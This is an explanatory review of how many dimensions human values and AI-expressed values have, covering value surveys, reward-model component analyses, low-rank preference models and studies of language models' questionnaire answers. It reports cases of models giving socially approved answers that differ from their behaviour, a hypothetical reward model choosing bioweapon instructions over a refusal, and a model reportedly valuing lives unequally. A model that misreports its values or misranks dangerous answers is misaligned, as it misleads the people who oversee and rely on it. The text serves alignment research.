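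The data come from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which have together interviewed about half a million people in almost 100 countries. But *Cultural values* explains that the two dimensions come from a factor analysis of only ten questions. They account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on those questions. Inglehart and Welzel's *Exploring the Unknown* (2005) reports that in an earlier analysis by Inglehart, which used more than 20 variables, two dimensions accounted for over half of the variation between countries. The same two dimensions appeared again when the survey added 23 countries.

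These percentages describe country averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between people. Suppose a survey has ten questions, and a fifth of the variation in each answer is between countries. Suppose also that the country averages for any two questions correlate at 0.7, but within each country the answers are uncorrelated. A single dimension then accounts for 73% of the variation between country averages but only 23% of the variation between people.

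National scores can therefore be a poor guide to individuals. *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* tested whether such scores, including those on Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions, predicted how people define happiness. The scores explained between 0.45% and 3.89% of the variation in whether a person mentioned a particular idea, such as the absence of negative feelings. Nationality still matters. Inglehart and Baker found in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* that people of different religions in the same society differ much less in their values than people in different countries do.

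Researchers also dispute whether country averages can be compared. Critics say they can be only if people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answer wherever they live, a condition known as *measurement invariance*. If people in one country read a question about family differently, or use the top of the scale more freely, their average will differ even if their values are the same. A habit of giving high ratings could affect many questions at once and look like a dimension. *Clusters of cultures* describes how the founders of this research approached the problem. Geert Hofstede, who compared IBM workers in different countries, argued that any differences between such similar people had to be cultural. Schwartz gave more weight to the critics' condition and held that researchers shouldn't compare countries on values whose meaning varies between them.

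The count of two also comes partly from theory. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), Inglehart and Welzel say they expected two dimensions, one linked to industrialisation and the other to the rise of post-industrial society. The survey contains hundreds of questions, and other choices lead to other counts. *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility*, a data-science analysis of the same survey, lists five dimensions in its title.

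### Moral concerns and dictionary words

Moral foundations theory covers a narrower subject, the considerations that people treat as morally relevant. The original version had five, called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to the theory, people everywhere share these foundations but weigh them differently. Psychologists have built a questionnaire to measure the weights.

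Researchers have had difficulty getting five factors out of the answers. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, studied 11,496 people and found that none of the existing models fitted well. They ended up with seven foundations, which separated, for example, loyalty to one's clan from loyalty to one's country, and purity from sanctity. Their data also supported two broader factors, one for concerns about individuals and one for concerns that bind groups together. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* notes that other researchers have suggested reducing the five foundations to these two. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports that in a study of 27 countries, the calculation for the five-factor model didn't settle on a solution.

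A new version of the questionnaire, published in 2023 and tested in 19 countries, has six factors because it splits fairness into equality (giving everyone the same) and proportionality (giving people what they deserve). An AI could satisfy one idea of fairness while violating the other. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* mentions liberty, honour and ownership as possible further foundations.

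All of these questionnaires start from what psychologists think is worth asking. A *lexical* study starts from the dictionary instead, on the assumption that language is more likely to have words for characteristics that matter more (*From Affect to Values*). In *Lexical Derivation of the PINT Taxonomy of Goals*, Wilkowski, Fetterman and colleagues (2019) found 1,060 English words that name possible goals and asked 1,026 people how committed they were to pursuing or avoiding each one.

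Principal component analysis produced four components that appeared in both samples: prominence, inclusiveness, negativity prevention (avoiding bad things) and tradition. Answers from another 1,396 people to a shorter questionnaire supported the same four.

In a passage that ZME Science quotes, the team says the words themselves may not suit other cultures. "Church" would be a poor marker of tradition in a non-Christian culture, and "fatness" would be a poor example of something to avoid where people worry more about starvation. The team still expects the underlying ideas to matter in other large, industrialised societies.

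Some lists of goals are longer. Stover and Benight (2023), in *Development of the Personal Goal Identification Scale*, began with a theory meant to list every possible human goal, and reported that a model with 24 correlated factors fit acceptably.

### Why the counts differ

| What people answered | What the analysis compares | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's value questionnaires | People | 10 or 19 values around 2 axes |
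| Ten questions from the World Values Survey | Countries | 2 |
| First moral foundations questionnaire | People | 5 in theory, 2 or 7 in other analyses |
| Second moral foundations questionnaire | People | 6 |
| 1,060 goal words | People | 4 |
| Personal Goal Identification Scale | People | 24 |

The number of dimensions a survey finds depends partly on how many questions it asks. Schwartz's team used three questions for each value, the minimum for the analysis it wanted to do, so 57 questions could support at most 19 values. By the same rule, the ten questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's map could support only three dimensions. The European Social Survey uses a shorter version of Schwartz's questionnaire, and researchers could separate only seven values in its data. Adding a few questions about food to a value questionnaire would probably produce a new factor for love of eating.

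The analysis of 1,060 goal words had no such limit on the number of components it could produce, yet it produced only four, which is better evidence that people's goals differ in a few broad ways. But the count depends on the rule for deciding which components to keep, and a rule that keeps only those that reappear in a second sample will tend to favour broad ones.

In the invented table of four questions, the number of dimensions depends on the rule. One common rule keeps every direction with a variance above 1, which gives two dimensions. Another keeps enough directions to cover 90% of the variation, which gives three. *An Exploration of the Structure of Goal Representation* found a similar ambiguity in real data. When 669 people rated more than 2,000 of their own goals on 31 scales, the ratings yielded one structure with four components and another with six.

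Researchers also count dimensions for different purposes. Schwartz's team wanted to know how finely it could divide values and still distinguish them in people's answers, which leads to a large number. Wilkowski's team wanted a small set of components to summarise hundreds of words. The small-target argument depends on the number of independent ways a goal could fail, and neither purpose leads to that number.

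### What nearly everyone shares

Factors describe differences between people, so a value that everyone shares can't produce a factor. If every respondent gave "not being tortured" the highest rating, the answers would have no variance and so couldn't correlate with anything else. The analysis would produce no dimension for torture, even though nearly everyone would reject an AI whose goal ignored torture.

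The problem remains when agreement is nearly complete. Suppose 990 out of 1,000 people rate avoiding torture at 6 out of 6 and the other ten rate it at 5. The standard deviation is about 0.1, compared with 1.44 for one of the questions about wealth in Schwartz's 2012 study. The variance is about 200 times smaller, so the torture question would have almost no effect on an analysis of the raw ratings. A researcher could rescale the answers so that every question had the same variance, but this would only magnify the ten unusual ratings.

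Schwartz's actual data show a milder version of this pattern. On the six-point scale, people rated caring for those close to them most important, with an average of 5.41 and the smallest standard deviation, 0.60. Power over money and resources had the lowest average, 3.05, and the largest standard deviation, 1.22. The most important value therefore had about a quarter of the variance of the least important one. This may partly reflect the scale, since ratings near the top have little room to vary.

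Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, observed that researchers, including themselves, had focused almost entirely on differences in what people value. They looked for similarities in general samples from 13 countries, teachers from 56 and students from 54, and found a lot of agreement. On average, benevolence ranked first and power last in all three sets. The ratings in 83% of the samples correlated at 0.80 or higher with the average pattern across countries.

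The black African samples were exceptions to this agreement, ranking conformity first and giving unusually little importance to self-direction. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) also reports substantial differences between individuals, even though most groups' averages follow a similar order.

We can't assume that AI systems rank values in the order most people do. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that this common order reflects human nature and what societies need to function. Children learn to be helpful and loyal within the family, for example, because groups would otherwise suffer constant conflict. An AI doesn't grow up in a family or depend on a group in the same way. It might still learn the same priorities from human writing, but we can't find out whether it has by surveying people.

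Suppose an acceptable goal has to meet a hundred requirements, and people agree about 96 of them and differ about the other four. A survey could find at most four dimensions. If an AI had a 50% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, its chance of satisfying a given person on all hundred would be about one in 10^30. If training reliably gave it the 96 shared values, that chance would be one in 16. The survey results would be the same in both cases, because the survey measures variation among people, not among possible AIs.

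Surveys also leave out most things that nobody wants. Value questionnaires usually list desirable goals, so the opposite of one value on Schwartz's circle is another value that somebody might reasonably prefer. *What is the “Opposite” of a Value?* (Wilkowski, Williamson and colleagues, 2022) added undesirable goals. In its two studies, with a total of 541 people, universalism appeared opposite elitism, tradition opposite rebellion, and self-enhancement opposite disrepute. An AI could have many more goals that no person would choose, and we couldn't count them from a list of human values.

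The correlations may not carry over to AI either. Schwartz thinks the circle comes from the conflicts and compatibilities people meet in everyday decisions. Somebody who works every evening to get ahead has less time to help the neighbours, so ambition competes with benevolence. An AI that could run many copies of itself wouldn't face that trade-off, though it might face others. Arbital makes a similar point with freedom and happiness.

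### How much disagreement an AI has to handle

The small counts are more useful for estimating how much an AI would need to learn about each person's values. Even an AI that had all the shared values right would need to deal with people who want different things. If most of their differences fall along a few dimensions, it wouldn't have to learn each person's values from scratch. Placing somebody at one of ten levels on each of four factors takes about 13 bits, and doing the same for Schwartz's 19 values takes about 63. A short questionnaire could supply that much information.

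These scores wouldn't tell the AI everything it needed to know, because the factors don't fully explain each answer, and two people with the same scores could still disagree about a particular decision. The unexplained part can matter, as it does with immigration, where a single security score would hide the difference between people who worry about society and people who worry about themselves. People's stated general moral values also do little to predict their everyday behavior, as the title of *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* indicates.

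People can disagree strongly even when their values differ along only a few dimensions. Those at opposite ends of a single dimension may want laws that the other side finds intolerable, and knowing exactly where each of them stands doesn't give an AI a policy that both would accept. But it is easier to look for a compromise along four dimensions than along a hundred.

Researchers have given some of the same questionnaires to language models to see what values their answers express. Developers also show people two answers and ask which is better, and these choices give more direct evidence than questionnaires do of how people disagree about the way an AI should behave.

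## How many components predict human preference judgments

Developers train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers, on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If a few components were enough to predict people's choices, developers might have only a few things to get right.

### From choices to components

A reward model first turns a request and an answer into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Its last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Researchers usually assume that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between the answers' scores. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of one point gives a 73% chance and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the weights to make the choices people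 made as probable as possible.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, for detail and politeness. Answer A has 3 and 1, and answer B has 1 and 2. If the weights are 1 for detail and 3 for politeness, A scores 6 and B scores 7, so A has a 27% chance of being preferred. The two weights define a direction in the space of embeddings, and the prediction depends on how far A lies from B in that direction.

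In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions without training a new reward model. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen answer's, then took the principal components of the differences. Embeddings of 2,048 numbers give 2,048 components, and each component can serve as a reward model by itself.

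These components depend very little on what people chose. If someone had picked B instead of A, the difference would have changed sign but added just as much to the variance around zero. The components therefore mainly describe how the answers in the dataset differ. The choices matter later, when researchers decide how much weight to give each component and which end of it is good.

Luo and colleagues also argue mathematically that the best reward direction is approximately a principal component. But their argument contains a constant whose sign they don't specify. Because that constant is negative (−1/4) and they assume the differences average zero, the only solution gives every answer the same score. The case for using the components therefore rests on the experiments.

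### What the components predicted

Luo and colleagues used 550,000 comparisons, some judged by people and some by GPT models. They took the embeddings from two existing reward models, with about 2 billion and 8 billion weights. They then tested the first 100 components on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and on RPR, which covers more specific qualities such as humour and scientific rigour.

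With the smaller model, the first component alone picked the preferred answer in 73.5% of RewardBench comparisons, about the same as a conventionally trained score (73.3%). The first component probably did this well because the network had already learned to score answers, so good and bad answers had very different embeddings. Other components did better on particular qualities. The tenth, for example, was right about humour 96% of the time, compared with 69% for the conventional score. Most of the best components were among the first 40.

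The 96% is somewhat inflated because it is the best result out of 100 components on a small set of comparisons. With random guessing on 80 comparisons, the best of 100 components would get about 64% right. Luck can't explain the result for humour, but it may explain some of the smaller gains.

The team also combined the components, giving more weight to those that did well at predicting a few examples of each quality (15 for RewardBench and five for RPR). As a check, it did the same with 100 random directions.

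| Test | Reward model | Conventional score | Random directions (better of two kinds) | First 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Smaller | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| RewardBench | Larger | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| RPR | Smaller | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| RPR | Larger | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Safety part of RewardBench | Smaller | 75.9% | 80.0% | 78.3% |
| Safety part of RewardBench | Larger | 89.1% | 90.3% | 88.5% |

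With the smaller model, random directions achieved about two-thirds of the gain on RewardBench, so much of the benefit came from having many directions and a few examples for choosing among them. On safety, the components did no better than random directions.

This experiment could support a count of one, 40 or 100 dimensions. A single component matches a conventional score, most of the best components are among the first 40, and accuracy stops improving at about 100. The useful number also depends on the subject. Ordinary chat relied mainly on the first few components, but the weights for safety and for difficult chat questions were spread fairly evenly over all 100. Luo and colleagues left open whether the last components contain noise or subtle preferences.

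### How many directions separate one person from another

Preference data can also show how people differ. Suppose a table has a row for each person and a column for each possible answer, and each entry is how much that person likes that answer. A *low-rank* model assumes that every row is a weighted mixture of the same few basic rows, and the rank is the number of basic rows. One basic row might have high values for short answers and another for formal ones. A few weights, one for each basic row, then describe each person.

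*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) found that using more than six components improved predictions very little. The data came from PRISM, a collection of feedback on language models from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The method requires participants to judge the same answers, which PRISM's participants had not done, so the researchers had GPT-4o play the participants, using their profiles, and supply the judgments. The six components therefore describe differences among GPT-4o's simulations of these people, and the real people may differ in ways their profiles don't mention.

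Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reported in *LoRe* that a low-rank model predicted 71.0% of real choices in PRISM, compared with 62.5% for one reward model shared by everybody. They tried ranks from 2 to 50 and used the one that worked best on separate data.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, later found a bug in LoRe's published code. It put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answers but not the chosen ones, so a model could identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. When they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe had started from. They say the LoRe team confirmed in private correspondence that the bug had affected the published figures.

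Eldagla and colleagues then split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They fitted this model to 200 people from another dataset, Community Alignment, who had typically made 225 comparisons each. It predicted about 67% of choices, compared with 64% for the original reward model, and its accuracy was about the same at every rank from 1 to 20. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

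This doesn't show that everyone wants the same things. When the team added an artificial disagreement between two groups to PRISM, the method detected it, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The team notes that the method could still have missed weaker disagreements.

In another test, the team invented 60 people whose tastes varied over ten qualities. A rank-one model predicted 89% of their choices, and accuracy stopped improving by rank four. Estimating the number of qualities from the accuracy curve would therefore have given far too few, perhaps partly because some of the ten overlapped.

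The shared direction is a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers, so it may combine accuracy, clarity, kindness and anything else that most people like in an answer, rather than represent one value. As with surveys, the rank counts the ways people differ, not the things they agree on. A weighted sum also lets enough helpfulness make up for danger, which the small-target argument's second premise rules out. The model also failed to predict a third of the choices. Some may be careless clicks, but others may reflect values it doesn't capture.

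Researchers also often assume low rank. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) states this assumption explicitly for its own model. A study that tests ranks only up to 50 can't show that people differ in 500 ways.

### How many examples it takes to learn many values

The LessWrong post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that AI systems can learn human values only because evolution squeezed human motivation through a small number of narrow channels. It supports this with a formula from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who studied how a machine can learn a task such as driving by watching an expert. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise a weighted sum of k known features. The machine will then probably do almost as well as the expert if the number of demonstrations,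 m, is at least

m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here ε is how far the machine may fall short, and δ is the chance that it falls short by more. The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. The discount factor, γ, sets how far ahead the expert looks, which is about ten steps at 0.9 and about a hundred at 0.99.

With ten features and γ = 0.9, ε(1 − γ) is 0.01, and its square is 0.0001. Dividing 20 by that gives 200,000. Multiplying by the natural logarithm of 400, which is about 6, gives about 1.2 million demonstrations.

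| Horizon | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

A hundred times as many features require about 177 times as many demonstrations. Small errors on many features can add up, so each estimate has to be about ten times as precise, which takes a hundred times as much data. The rest of the increase is needed because, with a thousand estimates, at least one is more likely to be badly wrong.

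The number of demonstrations needed grows far more slowly than the target shrinks, since the same increase in features would make the target 10^990 times smaller at p = 0.1. The horizon matters about as much as the number of features, because looking ten times as far ahead takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. Cutting the permitted shortfall from 0.1 to 0.01 also takes a hundred times as many.

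Abbeel and Ng's formula gives a number of demonstrations that is enough even in unfavourable cases, so a real system might need far fewer. The formula therefore does not show that learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, which is the condition under which the post concludes that we are doomed.

The formula is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes somebody has already listed the features. If the list leaves out something people care about, even 21 billion demonstrations don't guarantee that the machine will learn it. The result also covers only whether the machine performs about as well as the expert overall, so the machine could do badly on a feature with a small weight.

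The post proposes asking people to make N comparisons about values and measuring how well a model predicts their other choices as N increases. If values have about ten dimensions, accuracy should rise quickly and then flatten at around 150 comparisons. The author claims confidence in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

Such an elbow would be hard to interpret because it would depend on what the model already knows and which questions people answer, as well as on how many values they have. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench leveled off after about 15 examples, but those examples only set the weights on components that already existed. Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 carefully chosen questions were as informative as more than 40 random ones. Commenters on the post also doubted that finding only a few directions would show that values are simple.

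### Rare choices with high stakes

The most serious problem with all these counts is that they reflect how often something comes up in the data rather than how much it matters. Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, and a direction with little variance can still be important.

*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) used language models' embeddings to predict brain activity in people listening to speech. A few tens of directions in the embeddings were enough when the researchers selected them by how well they predicted the activity, with an average of 20 in one dataset. When they ranked directions by variance instead, they generally needed hundreds to predict the activity as well, because many high-variance directions did little to help.

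The directions useful for predicting values may matter in only a few comparisons, as well as being far down the list of components. Suppose 55 of 550,000 comparisons are between a refusal and working instructions for a biological weapon. The two answers differ by ten units along a "danger" direction in those pairs and don't differ along it in any others. In every pair, the answers also differ by about one unit in length. The variance along the danger direction is then only 1% of the variance in length, and the direction could rank below hundreds that describe style.

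Accuracy would hardly reflect the problem either. A model that chose the instructions all 55 times would lose only 0.01 percentage points. But if each of those mistakes did a million times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 55 would account for more than 99% of the total harm, even if the model also got a third of the ordinary comparisons wrong. The accuracy curve would flatten long before the model learned the preference that prevents most of this harm.

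Rescaling every direction to the same variance wouldn't solve this, here or in surveys. Developers can collect more comparisons that involve danger, which would make the danger direction rank higher among the components, but the number of components would then partly depend on what they thought to ask about. They can also weight each mistake by the harm it would do, but they would need to know that harm, and they have the fewest examples of the worst outcomes.

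## Structure and consistency of the values language models express

Researchers study the values language models express by making the models choose between outcomes, giving them psychologists' questionnaires, or looking for values in the text they write. Some of these studies test whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, and others count the dimensions along which the answers vary. A model's values can be consistent without being simple. For example, a model that scored each outcome by adding up a hundred separate considerations would still make fully consistent choices.

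### Choices that fit one ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of these outcomes. They asked most questions ten times, and they showed each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first.

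They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. They assumed that each outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. If one outcome has a mean of 1, another has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model should pick the first 76% of the time. The utilities fit well if they also predict choices that weren't used to fit them.

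Larger models were more consistent by this test and produced fewer cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were cycles, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss settled each pair.

This consistency greatly reduces the number of separate facts needed to describe a model's preferences. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so an arbitrary list of choices takes 124,750 bits to write down, while a complete ranking takes only about 3,770. But every ranking is equally consistent, including one with the asteroid at the top, so we can't infer from this result what share of rankings would be acceptable or how many values underlie them.

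Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject.

Models that avoid cycles in their preferences can still fail other tests of consistency. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models scored between 0.957 and 1.000 for avoiding cycles, where 1 means no cycles, but they violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this rule, someone who prefers tea to coffee shouldn't switch to coffee because juice is also available. If a model does switch, a ranking fitted to its choices between pairs may not predict what it picks from a longer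 list.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also found inconsistency in numerical answers. It asked six models to judge the preferences of a user described to them. Their answers to different types of question didn't fit any single dollar value for each item, and sometimes changed which of two offers was better. But a model could be bad at judging somebody else's preferences and still have consistent preferences of its own.

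### What changes when a model can answer "no preference"

Mazeika and colleagues' most widely discussed finding was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between every pair of countries from a list of 11. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included that option.

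An exchange rate of ten to one between lives can come from a weak preference. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of saving N lives rises with the logarithm of N. For a model that is nearly indifferent to numbers, saving ten times as many people might add only 0.23 to the utility. If that model also values one Japanese life 0.23 more than one American life, its exchange rate is ten American lives to one Japanese life. With a standard deviation of 1 on each utility, it would pick the Japanese life over the American one only 56% of the time. A model that almost always picked the Japanese life could have the same exchange rate.

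Mazeika and colleagues allow for some kinds of indifference. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, for example, GPT-4o picked whichever was labelled option A. It consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns the $3,000 choice into a tie. Averaging doesn't remove a slight but steady lean towards one country, which a model might not show if it could choose a neutral answer.

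However, a neutral answer also lets a model avoid the question. Developers may have trained GPT-4o to say that all lives are equally valuable, and it could say so but still treat people unequally when it had to allocate something. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), the effect of a neutral option depended on where it was offered. When models could be neutral about abstract values, their remaining preferences better predicted their forced choices in concrete scenarios, because the weak preferences had dropped out. When they could also be neutral in the scenarios, many chose "depends" or "equal preference" so often that the correlation between their abstract preferences and their scenario choices fell to about zero or below.

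Khan and colleagues also found that trivial changes of format had large effects on models' responses. They gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Listing the options in reverse, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. In a hiring exercise, the models compared cover letters written to express opposite cultural values, and requiring them to give reasons before the rating changed their preferences.

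This result can be right even though Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, or put the questions after long software logs. Suppose that utilities have a standard deviation of 1 across outcomes, and that each new wording shifts each outcome's utility by a separate random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The rankings from two wordings will still have a correlation of about 0.92, because the shifts are small compared with the differences between most outcomes. But if two outcomes are only 0.2 apart, a given wording will reverse their order about a third of the time.

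Whether a model's values count as stable therefore depends on how fine the relevant distinctions are. There is much stronger evidence that models stably prefer less poverty to an asteroid impact than that they stably prefer one country to another. An acceptable goal may need to get some of the finer distinctions right too.

### Looking for the human circle

Researchers can use Schwartz's questionnaire, which arranges people's values in a circle, to compare the structure of models' values with that of people's. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) gave the questionnaire's 57 questions to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. Each model answered 300 times for each combination of five prompts and two settings for the randomness of its output. The team mapped the 19 values by how they correlated across these runs, then compared the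 map with one based on the people in Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 cultural groups.

| What the prompt told the model about itself | Mismatch with the human map (0 = identical) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| A short character sketch the model had written | 0.22–0.58 |
| One value that it holds | 0.10–0.23 |

With the plain prompt, a model tended either to give almost the same answers every time or to answer questions about the same value inconsistently. The circle appeared clearly only when the prompt gave the model a value to hold, such as protecting nature or obeying all rules. Models matched the human ranking of the values by importance more closely, with a correlation above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt.

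Rozen and colleagues also found that a model playing someone who cares about one value gives high scores to that value's neighbours on the circle and low scores to the values opposite. The average scores roughly follow a sine wave around the circle. If every profile were exactly such a wave, two numbers would be enough to reproduce all 19 scores in it. The correlations in Schwartz's data imply that people's values vary in at least three dimensions, so the people the model plays may have simpler values than real people.

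The circle can appear even without respondents. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) recovered Schwartz's dimensions from embeddings of the questions' wording. A language model may therefore reproduce the circle because it has learned from text that people who love adventure tend to dislike rules. A model could learn this about human values whatever its own goals were.

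Results from other questionnaires are mixed. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models answer four questionnaires about work. On one about job performance, the human factors reappeared in all 30 models for which the analysis reached a solution. On another, about work engagement, the average similarity to the human factors was higher, at 0.86. But random data scored 0.76, and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance.

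The number of factors also varies by model. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) used one questionnaire about how students learn and found four factors in Gemini's answers, five in Claude's and Mistral's, six in GPT's and seven in LLaMa's. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), models' answers to personality questionnaires generally fit the human factors poorly. Questionnaires about values have also produced correlations that don't match the theory, but scoring the values in models' free-form text largely reproduced Schwartz's circle.

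### Counting values in models' own text

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to build a list of values from what models write instead of starting with a human theory. They used language models to label the values in a large collection of model-written text, then merged those with similar meanings, reducing 1,183 labels to 123. They asked 33 models for advice on 123 dilemmas, one for each value, and scored the replies.

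Principal component analysis gave five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. On data the team had held back, the five factors had a comparative fit index of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad groups of values and 0.23 for his ten basic values. The five factors fit best by this measure but fell far short of the usual standard of 0.90, and they did slightly worse than Schwartz's values on a common measure of error.

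Much of the variation came from the researchers' own instructions. Each of the 33 models answered under 21 different prompts, and each of the 693 combinations counted as a subject. One prompt asked for a helpful assistant. The other 20 assigned the model something to desire, with 19 covering Schwartz's refined values and one covering animal welfare, so 660 of the 693 subjects were playing a character. The five factors mainly describe how models respond to such instructions, and models that aren't assigned values might differ in other ways.

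The factors also group values that an AI developer would want to check separately. The social responsibility factor covers more than 40 values, including equity and honesty. It accounts for about 79% of the variation in equity but only about 25% in honesty. A model could therefore score well on social responsibility and still be dishonest.

Real conversations are a less artificial source. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, looked for the values that appear in people's conversations with language models and arranged them in a hierarchy. This avoids deciding in advance which values to ask about, but a hierarchy gives a different count at each level. "Honesty" and "transparency" might be two values near the bottom and part of one family near the top. Counts can differ widely even within one project, as Ye and colleagues could report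 1,183 values, 123 or five.

A long list of value labels doesn't show that the values are independent. When Ye and colleagues applied their 123 labels to 512 real conversations, each conversation matched about 48 labels on average, so the labels must overlap a great deal. Ordinary conversations also rarely show what a model would do with great power, so the list could be missing values that matter only when it has such power.

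### How answering habits change the count

People often give the answer that sounds best on questionnaires, and language models seem to do this too. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more questions. The shift was larger in more capable models. The paper also describes a study in which three models tended to agree with statements regardless of their content, even when two statements contradicted each other. This shifted the models' answers by up to 1.5 points.

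Both habits can make many values look like a few. Suppose a questionnaire measures 20 independent values with one answer each. Half of the variation in each answer comes from the value, and half from how strongly a model leans towards approved answers. Every pair of answers then has a correlation of 0.5, and the participation ratio is about 3.5 instead of 20.

Noise has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. If all 20 answers depend on a single value, but half of the variation in each comes from accidents of wording that affect only that question, every pair of answers again has a correlation of 0.5. The participation ratio is again about 3.5, although the true number of values is one. The two cases produce identical tables of correlations, so no factor analysis of those tables can distinguish a model with 20 values from a model with one.

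Researchers can separate these cases by asking each question in several ways. Averaging the answers over four wordings reduces the noise, which lowers the ratio in the single-value case from 3.5 to about 1.5. The ratio stays at 3.5 in the other case because the bias towards approved answers affects every wording equally.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found one dominant dimension in the differences between 50 models across 45 questionnaires. The study deliberately kept the randomness in the models' output because noise tends to weaken correlations and make a shared dimension harder to find. Noise therefore probably doesn't explain the dominant dimension, but a shared habit of giving approved answers could. *Plausible but Not Valid* found a milder version of the same pattern. On all four work questionnaires, models' answers depended more on one general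 factor than people's did.

The scoring can also create false connections between values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used five language models to decide which of Schwartz's ten values each question in the World Values Survey measures. All five assigned a question about the importance of friends to both stimulation and conformity, which are supposed to conflict. The same answer then counts towards both scores, which makes the two values look more alike than they are.

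A third cause of false simplicity is that all the answers may come from one character. Developers train most models to play a helpful, harmless assistant, and models from different companies may play much the same one. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as the models grew. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models faced 3,000 everyday dilemmas, and the values in their choices correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, also reports that alignment training narrows the range of values models express.

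This agreement among models is more relevant to the small-target argument than agreement among people is, because the models come from the training that developers actually use. Their similarity suggests that training produces models within a small part of the space of expressed values. But that part could be the wrong one, and a flaw shared by every model would not add to the count of dimensions, just as a value shared by every person would not.

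Making models choose between two statements that sound equally good can reduce their tendency to give socially approved answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) does this for personality. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) has people and models sort the same 140 statements, which stops a respondent from agreeing strongly with all of them. Both methods have the problem Khan and colleagues raised, because a respondent with no preference still has to rank one statement above another.

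### From answers to actions

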